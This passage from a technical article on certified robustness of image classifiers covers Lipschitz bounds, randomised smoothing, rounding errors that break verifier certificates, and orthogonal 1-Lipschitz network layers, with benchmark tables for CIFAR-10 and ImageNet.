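| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The timeouts matter when comparing networks. In the first row, the share of images that are both correct and robust lies between 66.0% and 72.6%, depending on how the timed-out cases would have ended. For the wide network in the second row, it lies between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wide network therefore has lower certified accuracy but may be more robust. Settling such questions takes a lot of computing time, and the 2,994 timeouts alone took about 35 days.

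All six networks were trained with a method designed to make them easy to certify, so the table doesn't show how well α,β-CROWN would do on ordinary networks. The percentages also aren't comparable with Euclidean results. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the set with ε = 2/255 includes changes of Euclidean size up to 0.435, at its corners, but it includes every possible change only up to size 0.0078. A Euclidean certificate at radius 0.141 therefore neither implies a certificate for this set nor follows from one.

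Murray compared the two approaches on the same trained networks, using DeepPoly, a bound propagation method without branching. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, DeepPoly proved 41.3% of the test images correct and robust, against 36.0% for the global Lipschitz bound. On a classifier of clothing images, DeepPoly proved 49.4% and the Lipschitz bound 79.5%. DeepPoly had the easier task, since the changes it had to cover all lay inside the Euclidean ball that the Lipschitz check covered. However, these networks were fully connected and trained to have small Lipschitz bounds, which favours the Lipschitz check. For a network like Bose's, with a bound in the hundreds, the Lipschitz check would certify almost nothing at such radii.

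### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier out of the original one. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to an image many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and predicts the most frequent class. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most frequent class has a probability p above one half. Then the smoothed prediction can't change within a Euclidean distance of

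r = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

The original network's Lipschitz constant doesn't appear in this formula, so the formula still works when the product bound is 10⁴⁰. Averaging over the noise produces a function that can't change abruptly, even if the network's output does. The value of r changes by no more than the distance the image moves.

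The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, and it holds only with high probability because the program estimates p from samples and uses a lower confidence limit. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same class and the program accepts a 0.1% chance of error, the limit on p is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ, the largest possible with that many samples. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard procedure takes about 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph, or more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 photographs.

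Smoothing also works poorly on a network that was not trained on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists earlier results on CIFAR-10 for changes to an image's pixel values whose absolute values add up to at most 0.5. With Laplace noise, one method certified 12.8% of the images after ordinary training and 60.4% after training with noise. A classifier that gives every image the same label would score 10%. Someone who wants to certify an existing network with smoothing may therefore have to retrain it first.

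The statistics can go wrong too. Delattre and colleagues describe a second formula, which also uses the probability of the runner-up class:

r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

With p₁ = 0.45 and p₂ = 0.10, this formula gives a radius of 0.58σ, whereas the first formula gives no radius because p₁ is below one half. But the runner-up class isn't known in advance, so the program needs confidence limits for all the classes at once. With 1,000 classes and a total error probability of 0.1%, the simplest safe choice is to allow each class one thousandth of that total. Delattre and colleagues found that earlier papers had divided the error probability incorrectly, so their certificates could fail more often than stated. Delattre and colleagues' method groups unlikely classes together, so it needs fewer limits.

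*RRISE* avoids most of the sampling by training a second network to predict the outcome from a single run. Its certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of the sampling method's, but its guarantee is weaker. The stated error probability is an average over images drawn from the same source as the calibration images, so it doesn't cover an image that an attacker has chosen. The proof also applies to the smoothed classifier's prediction throughout the ball, but the deployed system returns the second network's prediction. The two agree at the original image with high probability, but they may disagree after an attacker alters it.

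### When the arithmetic isn't exact

Computers round the result of nearly every calculation. The float32 format keeps about seven significant digits, and float16 keeps about three. Near one million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.03 to 1,000,000 gives exactly 1,000,000. Subtracting 1,000,000 then leaves zero instead of 0.03.

Rounding can invalidate a certificate in two places, one of which is the calculation of the radius. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes attacks that search for adversarial examples just inside a computed radius. They succeeded in more than 50% of cases against random linear classifiers and in 15% against a digit classifier. The remedy is to calculate with intervals and round their ends outwards, so that the exact value stays inside.

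The other place is the network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to show that rounding there leads exact verifiers to approve predictions that aren't robust. A loose Lipschitz bound might seem safe from this, since it leaves slack that could absorb the rounding. Murray tested the idea on a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The search started from a test image, used an attack to cross the decision boundary, and then moved back towards the image in ever smaller steps. It looked for two neighbouring inputs that the network classifies differently even though the certifier approves the first. Murray collected 30 such pairs for each of three fully connected classifiers in float32, and also ran the search in two other formats:

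| Number format | Certified radius at which the certificate fails |
|---|---|
| float64 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| float32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float16 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

In float16, the failures reach radii larger than the 0.0071 that the product bound gave Bose's classifier. But they occur right next to the decision boundary, where margins are far smaller than 10. Murray found no false certificates for ordinary test images in float32 at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3. The slack was enough for these networks, but the certifier cannot check that it is enough.

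Someone who controls the weights can use up the safety margin that a loose bound leaves. Murray added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps almost cancel, and because they change only biases, the Lipschitz bound stays the same. In float32, they magnify the rounding errors about a million times. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within that distance that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the clothing and CIFAR-10 classifiers produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

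A larger Lipschitz bound can't solve this problem, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. Murray instead requires the margin to exceed the largest change the Lipschitz bound allows plus a separate limit on the rounding error anywhere in the ball. In float32, this lowers the certified share only from 95.7% to 95.5% for the digit classifier, but from 46.1% to 18.9% for the CIFAR-10 classifier. Measuring the rounding errors against a float64 run before deployment raises the CIFAR-10 share to 33.0%. In float16, the method certifies nothing.

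Murray tested only fully connected networks. The bound on rounding error grows with the number of inputs to a layer, which is 65,536 for an unrolled layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image. But each output of a 3 × 3 convolution is a sum of at most 576 nonzero products, so a rounding-error bound for convolutions could use 576 instead. It would have to fit the algorithm the software uses, since some libraries use fast convolution algorithms that round differently.

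Bound propagation has the same weakness. Even lenient accounting for float32 rounding cut DeepPoly's result on the CIFAR-10 classifier from 41.3% to 3.0%. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the calculations and behave differently in deployment. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

### Checking a published certificate

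A reader should first establish whether the bound is a proven upper bound or an estimate, such as a product of power-iteration norms. Anyone with access to the network can try to refute the bound by searching for a pair of inputs whose ratio of output change to input change exceeds it. One such pair is enough, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the bound holds.

A radius also needs a norm and a unit. On CIFAR-10, 36/255 normally refers to Euclidean distance with pixel values between 0 and 1. If the distance is measured after dividing the pixel values by 0.225, the same radius becomes 0.63.

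Certified percentages can count different things. Murray's 46.1% for CIFAR-10 includes wrong predictions that are certifiably stable, and the share that is both certified and correct is 36.0%. For methods with a time limit, readers need the number of timeouts. For smoothing, they need the noise level, the number of samples, the error probability and how the paper divides that probability among the classes. They also need to know whether the deployed system is the smoothed classifier, because the certificate doesn't cover the network underneath it.

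Verification software can also contain errors. In the main part of the 2026 contest, the organisers counted one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from fourth-placed NeuralSAT as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Tools must supply a counterexample when they report that a property fails, but they don't yet have to supply a checkable proof when they report that it holds. Ladner and colleagues describe such proofs as a long-term goal.

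The certificate should state the number format and software it covers. If an engineer converts a certified float32 network to float16, the certificate no longer applies.

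## Can a convolutional network be trained so that its bound is nearly tight?

Yes, training that takes the bound into account can bring it within a factor of about two of the measured sensitivity, and some network designs make it exact. Ordinary networks have enormous gap ratios because they are trained without regard to the bound. Tightening the bound lowers accuracy on unaltered images, called clean accuracy, and researchers disagree about why.

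*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) compares ordinary training with training that uses the Lipschitz bound, on the same CIFAR-10 architecture with six convolutional and two fully connected layers. After ordinary training, the network classified 85.7% of the test images correctly, but the Lipschitz bound certified none of them at a radius of 36/255. After training with the bound, clean accuracy was 77.0% and certified accuracy was 58.4%.

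The method, GloRo, adds an extra class to the network's output. If L is the current product bound and ε the target radius, the score of the extra class is the runner-up's score plus √2·Lε. The correct class beats it only if the margin exceeds √2·Lε, which is the condition for a certificate. The usual classification loss therefore rewards the network for raising its margins or lowering its bound. The resulting bounds on the Lipschitz constant are close together:

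| Images | Upper bound | Lower bound | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 1.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 2.1 |

The upper bounds rely on power iteration, so they are valid only if it has converged. The software had other faults too. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the reference implementation certified 98.42% of the digit images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius.

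### Penalising the norms

An older approach adds a penalty for large layer norms to the training loss. Araujo and colleagues penalised LipBound in a large residual network while also training it on adversarially altered images. They report significantly better accuracy under attack than with adversarial training alone, but this gain is empirical, not certified. A penalty also discourages large norms without capping them. If 20 layers each kept a norm of 1.5, the product bound would still be about 3,300.

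Cisse and colleagues used a different penalty for their Parseval networks, proportional to the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, which pushes all the singular values of a weight matrix W towards 1. Brau and colleagues show that one gradient step of the right size on this penalty turns each singular value σ into σ(3 − σ²)/2. Repeated steps take a value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. In training, however, the classification loss keeps pushing the weights away from orthogonality, so the matrix is only approximately orthogonal and its norm can exceed 1.

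Penalising a loose bound also makes a network smoother than its certificates require. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, give this as a reason why such networks have low clean accuracy. They trained with a local bound instead, and capped each activation at a learned upper limit so that more units stay constant near an image. Both clean and certified accuracy improved.

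### Why dividing by the norm isn't enough

A 1-Lipschitz network has a bound of 1 by construction. The simplest way to build one is to divide every layer by its norm, but this alone does not tighten the bound relative to the true constant or enlarge the certified radius. If the biases are rescaled to match, all the scores shrink by the same factor, which cancels in the certified radius. Dividing both kernels of the four-pixel network by 4 lowers its product bound from 16 to 1 and its true constant from 6 to 0.375, so the bound is still 2.67 times the true constant.

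The shrinking also makes such a network hard to train. In wide random networks with the He initialisation, a typical signal keeps its length even though each layer has a norm of about 2.83. Dividing each layer by its norm therefore shrinks the signal by a factor of about 33,000 over ten layers.

An orthogonal layer avoids this because all its singular values are 1. It scales all directions equally, so consecutive layers can't be misaligned. The ReLUs still remove part of the signal wherever a unit is off. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) recounts an earlier finding that standard ReLU networks with constrained layers can't even represent the absolute value function.

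A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to (x, −x) and the second adds the two ReLU outputs. Each layer has norm √2, so dividing each by its norm leaves |x|/2. With MaxMin, an activation that sorts two numbers in descending order, a network can compute |x| using two linear layers of norm 1. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, and MaxMin sorts this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2. The second layer subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

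Sorting only rearranges values, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which is orthogonal. If all the linear layers are orthogonal too, the network's Jacobian preserves the length of every change at every input. Unreachable activation patterns then don't loosen the bound, because the Jacobian has norm 1 for every pattern.

Real networks also change the number of values from layer to layer. A layer that reduces the number can have perpendicular rows of length 1, which preserve some changes and remove others. A chain of such layers, including ones that keep the number the same, still has a constant of exactly 1. But if one layer turns x into (x, 0) and the next keeps only the second value, each has norm 1, so the bound is 1, even though the output is always zero. The bound can therefore be loose in a network that first expands a colour image into many channels.

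### Why orthogonality is harder for convolutions

For a fully connected layer, several formulas turn any square matrix into an orthogonal one. The matrix of a convolution must be orthogonal and also keep its Toeplitz or circulant structure.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that a single-channel circular convolution preserves length only if it shifts the image, with or without a change of sign. To preserve length, the convolution's circulant matrix must be orthogonal, so any two of its columns must have an inner product of zero. These columns are shifted copies of the kernel. If the kernel had more than one nonzero weight, it could be shifted until only its first nonzero weight overlapped its last. The inner product would then be the product of those two weights, which isn't zero, so the kernel can have only one nonzero weight.

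This argument holds only if the image is large enough that the copies don't also overlap at the other end. On a signal of three values, for example, the kernel (2, 2, −1)/3 preserves length without being a shift. Hu and colleagues omit this condition from their theorem, but ordinary images are large enough for 3 × 3 kernels. The result doesn't apply to zero padding, where even a shift reduces length because it pushes values off the edge.

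Several channels give more freedom. The channel matrix at each frequency must be orthogonal, but it needn't be a simple shift. This is hard to achieve because a 3 × 3 kernel has only nine channel matrices of weights, which determine the matrices at all 1,024 frequencies of a 32 × 32 image.

### Reflections at each frequency

One solution is to make the matrix at each frequency orthogonal directly. The layer in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, called BRO, starts from a small unconstrained kernel. At each frequency, this kernel's response is a matrix V with c rows, one per channel, and fewer columns. The layer then uses

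W = I − 2V(V\*V)⁻¹V\*,

where V\* is the conjugate transpose. W reverses the part of a signal that lies in the space spanned by the columns of V and leaves the rest alone. It is a reflection, so it preserves length.

Suppose there are two channels and V is a single column with entries 1 and e^(iω), the responses of a kernel that copies the signal and one that shifts it. Then V\*V = 2, and W has zeros on its diagonal and off-diagonal entries −e^(−iω) and −e^(iω). The layer swaps the two channels, shifts them in opposite directions and changes their signs.

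In this example V\*V is the same at every frequency. Usually it varies, and the inverse spreads the kernel over the whole image, so the layer computes its output with Fourier transforms. It adds a border of zeros, transforms the image, multiplies by W at each frequency, transforms back and cuts the border off. On the enlarged image, the layer's matrix is doubly block circulant. Cutting off the border leaves a doubly block Toeplitz matrix, which has a norm of at most 1 but no longer preserves length exactly.

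Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) makes a convolution orthogonal without using the Fourier transform. If Aᵀ = −A, the matrix exponential I + A + A²/2 + … is orthogonal, and SOC approximates this sum by applying the same convolution repeatedly. The BRO paper warns that stopping the sum early can break the 1-Lipschitz guarantee. But with 12 terms, the usual number after training, and a kernel of norm at most 1, the error is about two billionths per layer, so rounding error matters more.

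### Rescaling the kernel

The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) of Prach and Lampert leaves the kernel small and only rescales its input channels. For any matrix P, it multiplies column i by

dᵢ = 1 / √( Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ ).

The rescaled matrix has norm at most 1. For an input x, its squared output length is the sum of dᵢxᵢ(PᵀP)ᵢⱼdⱼxⱼ over all i and j. Each product dᵢxᵢ·dⱼxⱼ is at most half the sum of the two squares in absolute value. Since PᵀP is symmetric, the total is at most Σᵢ xᵢ²dᵢ² Σⱼ|PᵀP|ᵢⱼ, which equals Σᵢ xᵢ², the squared length of the input.

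For a convolution, P is the large unrolled matrix, but a program can compute the entries of PᵀP directly from the kernel without building P, as Prach, Brau and colleagues explain in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*. These entries are the inner products of the kernel with shifted copies of itself. For the kernel (1, 2, 1), they are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. They add up to 16, so AOL divides the kernel by the square root of 16, which is 4, exactly the kernel's peak response.

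When the inner products have mixed signs, taking absolute values can make AOL divide by too much. For the filter (2, 1, −1), the inner products are −2, 1, 6, 1 and −2, and their absolute values sum to 12. AOL divides by √12 = 3.46, although the peak response is only 3.18, so the rescaled layer has a norm of 0.92 on a long signal. With ten such layers, the true constant would be at most 0.43 of the bound. According to Hu and colleagues, training in practice brings AOL layers close to orthogonality, which removes most of this gap.

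The sum of absolute values limits the response at every frequency, so the guarantee holds with circular or zero padding and for images of any size. After training, the rescaled layer is an ordinary convolution, so the rescaling doesn't slow it down.

### A layer built from the LipSDP condition

Both constructions so far control one layer at a time. LipSDP beats the product bound because it treats neighbouring layers together, and a layer can have this advantage built in. Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester designed the sandwich layer, which has two matrices with a ReLU between them. In its simplest form it computes

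f(x) = 2Aᵀ ReLU(Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

This is a network with one hidden layer and weight matrices W₁ = √2·B and W₂ = √2·Aᵀ. If we set U and all the multipliers to 1, the LipSDP condition requires 2I − 2AAᵀ − 2BBᵀ to be positive semidefinite. Here AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I, so this matrix is zero and the layer is 1-Lipschitz. The condition also holds whenever no eigenvalue of AAᵀ + BBᵀ exceeds 1.

The four-pixel network has this form. Let B be its first convolution divided by 4 and A its second divided by 4. At the four waves, the squared responses of A and B add up to 1, ½, 1 and ½, so the condition holds and 2A ReLU(Bx) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The original network is 8 times this function, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 8, which matches the LipSDP bound. Dividing each layer by its norm would divide the network's output by 16, twice as much as necessary.

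Brau and colleagues write the sandwich layer without the factor of 2. That version is still 1-Lipschitz, but its Lipschitz constant is at most ½, so ten of these layers in sequence would shrink any change in the input by a factor of at least 1,024.

For circular convolutions, a program constructs A and B separately at each frequency. The ReLU acts on pixel values, so the layer has to transform back to pixels before the ReLU and to frequencies again after it.

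A related design, the convex potential layer (CPL), has a skip connection:

f(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

The layer's Jacobian is I − 2WᵀDW/‖W‖², where D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each active unit and 0 for the rest. The singular values of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the Jacobian are at most 1. For a scalar input with W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, so the skip connection lets ReLUs represent the absolute value without loosening the bound. However, programs usually estimate ‖W‖ by power iteration, which can underestimate it and break the guarantee.

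### Certified accuracy from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Prach and colleagues trained networks with seven kinds of 1-Lipschitz layer, using the same architecture and loss, for 24 hours on one GPU. The best CIFAR-10 network of each kind had a certified accuracy between 61.1% and 66.3% at a radius of 36/255. SOC had the highest accuracy, but CPL was about a percentage point behind and needed less computation, so they recommended CPL overall.

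Larger networks and more training data have since raised these figures. BRONet is built from the BRO layers above. LipNeXt is the network of Hu and colleagues. The next table gives percentages for CIFAR-10, with AOL as an older comparison:

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large (2022) | 136 million | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
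| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The results on ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, are much lower:

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Radius | Clean | Certified |
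|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 36/255 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At the smaller radius, LipNeXt certifies only half a percentage point more than the BRONet with generated images, although it has 23 times as many parameters. Its advantage is clearer at radius 1, where an earlier network with 51 million parameters certified 14.2%. Even radius 1 is a small change for a photograph, about two-thirds of a brightness step per value when spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image.

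LipNeXt belongs with the other orthogonal convolutional networks, although Hu and colleagues describe it as convolution-free. Each block multiplies the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts some of the resulting channels by one pixel in each of the four directions, and multiplies by Rᵀ. The network learns no kernel and never runs a standard convolution, but these three steps together are a circular convolution whose kernel covers a pixel and its four direct neighbours. The matrix of this convolution is doubly block circulant and orthogonal.

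The training algorithm moves each matrix along the set of orthogonal matrices, using a short approximation of the matrix exponential. The approximation errors accumulate, so the algorithm restores exact orthogonality once per pass through the data. Training also uses a number format with only two to three significant digits. Brau and colleagues warn that the bound's validity then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. If rounding raised each block's norm by 0.1%, the bound for 32 blocks would be 1.03 instead of 1. Computing the norms after training would correct the bound and would take little computation.

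### A tight bound doesn't make every certificate tight

Even an exact Lipschitz constant gives a tight certificate only for images whose margin falls at the maximum rate all the way to the decision boundary.

Suppose the score of the predicted class exceeds the next-highest score by |x| + 0.1. The slope of this gap has size 1 everywhere except at x = 0, so a Lipschitz bound of 1 on the gap is exact. At x = 1, the bound certifies a radius of 1.1. But the gap never reaches zero, so no change to x alters the prediction.

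Attacks on a 37-million-parameter BRONet show how much room this leaves. AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks, and the last column is the share of CIFAR-10 images that are neither certified nor successfully attacked, among those the network classifies correctly:

| Radius | Certified | Correct under AutoAttack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2% |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4% |
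| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2% |

Some of the undecided images may have adversarial examples that the attacks missed. The share of undecided images grows with the radius, as we would expect if the margin often falls more slowly than the bound allows. If the network already attains its Lipschitz bound at other inputs, a tighter global bound can't certify these images, and certifying them would require a local method.

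### What limits these networks?

A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself prevent a classifier from separating the classes. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce also belongs to some Lipschitz function whose certificates are exact, for example one that uses the distance to the boundary as its score. So if images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, some function achieves perfect certified accuracy at radius ε.

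For ε = 36/255, the required distance is 0.28. On CIFAR-10 this is an average difference of about 1.3 brightness steps per value, which nearly any two different photographs exceed. A suitable function therefore almost certainly exists, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a given architecture can represent it or that training can find it.

Brau and colleagues cite proofs that partly answer this question by showing that networks with sorting activations, and 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. These proofs cover only functions with a single output, so they don't apply to a classifier with ten scores. The proof for sorting activations also applies only when distance is measured by the largest change in any one coordinate.

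The BRO paper argues that Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to give every image a large margin. Its theorem sets a lower limit on a loss that penalises small margins, and the limit rises as the network's complexity falls. But the paper's bound on that complexity is too large to be informative. When the Lipschitz constant and the target margin are both 1, the bound equals the average Euclidean norm of the images, which is about 28 for 32 × 32 colour images with values around one half. The lower limit on the loss is then negative, which adds no information because the loss is never negative.

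The paper's measurements are better evidence. No training image had a margin above 2, even when the loss rewarded large margins more strongly. The images themselves could also keep the margins low, since the margins of two images from different classes can't add up to more than √2 times the distance between them.

Experiments suggest that network capacity matters on large datasets. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 8 to 32 blocks raised it from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 128 blocks reached only 26.8%. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues found that enlarging the network further without more data raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, which suggests a shortage of data.

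Generated images relieve that shortage. Four million of them raised BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.6% to 78.3%. The kind of layer mattered much less. Seven kinds, each tested in the same architecture with generated images, gave certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3%. But improving accuracy this way takes a lot more data. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. The four million generated images doubled it more than six times but added only 7.7 percentage points, so they seem to help much less than real ones.

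The loss function matters too, because margins in a 1-Lipschitz network are small. If the correct class leads nine rivals by 1 each, softmax gives it a probability of only 23%. Ordinary cross-entropy therefore still has a large gradient on this image, although a margin of 0.2 is enough to certify it at a radius of 36/255. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.25 before the softmax raises the probability to 86%. Subtracting an offset from the correct class's score during training lowers the probability, so a larger margin is needed to reach the same loss.

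The loss in the BRO paper also reduces the weight of images that already have large margins. On a small CIFAR-10 network, replacing cross-entropy with this loss raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.5% to 76.9%.

Larger increases in the target radius lower clean accuracy much more. AOL Large certifies 6.5 percentage points more than BRONet at 108/255 when neither uses generated images, but its clean accuracy is 10 points lower. These two networks differ in their layers as well as their losses. Hu and colleagues trained two LipNeXt models for ImageNet with the same architecture and size but different settings, one for radius 36/255 and one for radius 1. The first classifies 57.0% of unaltered photographs correctly, and the second 41.0%.
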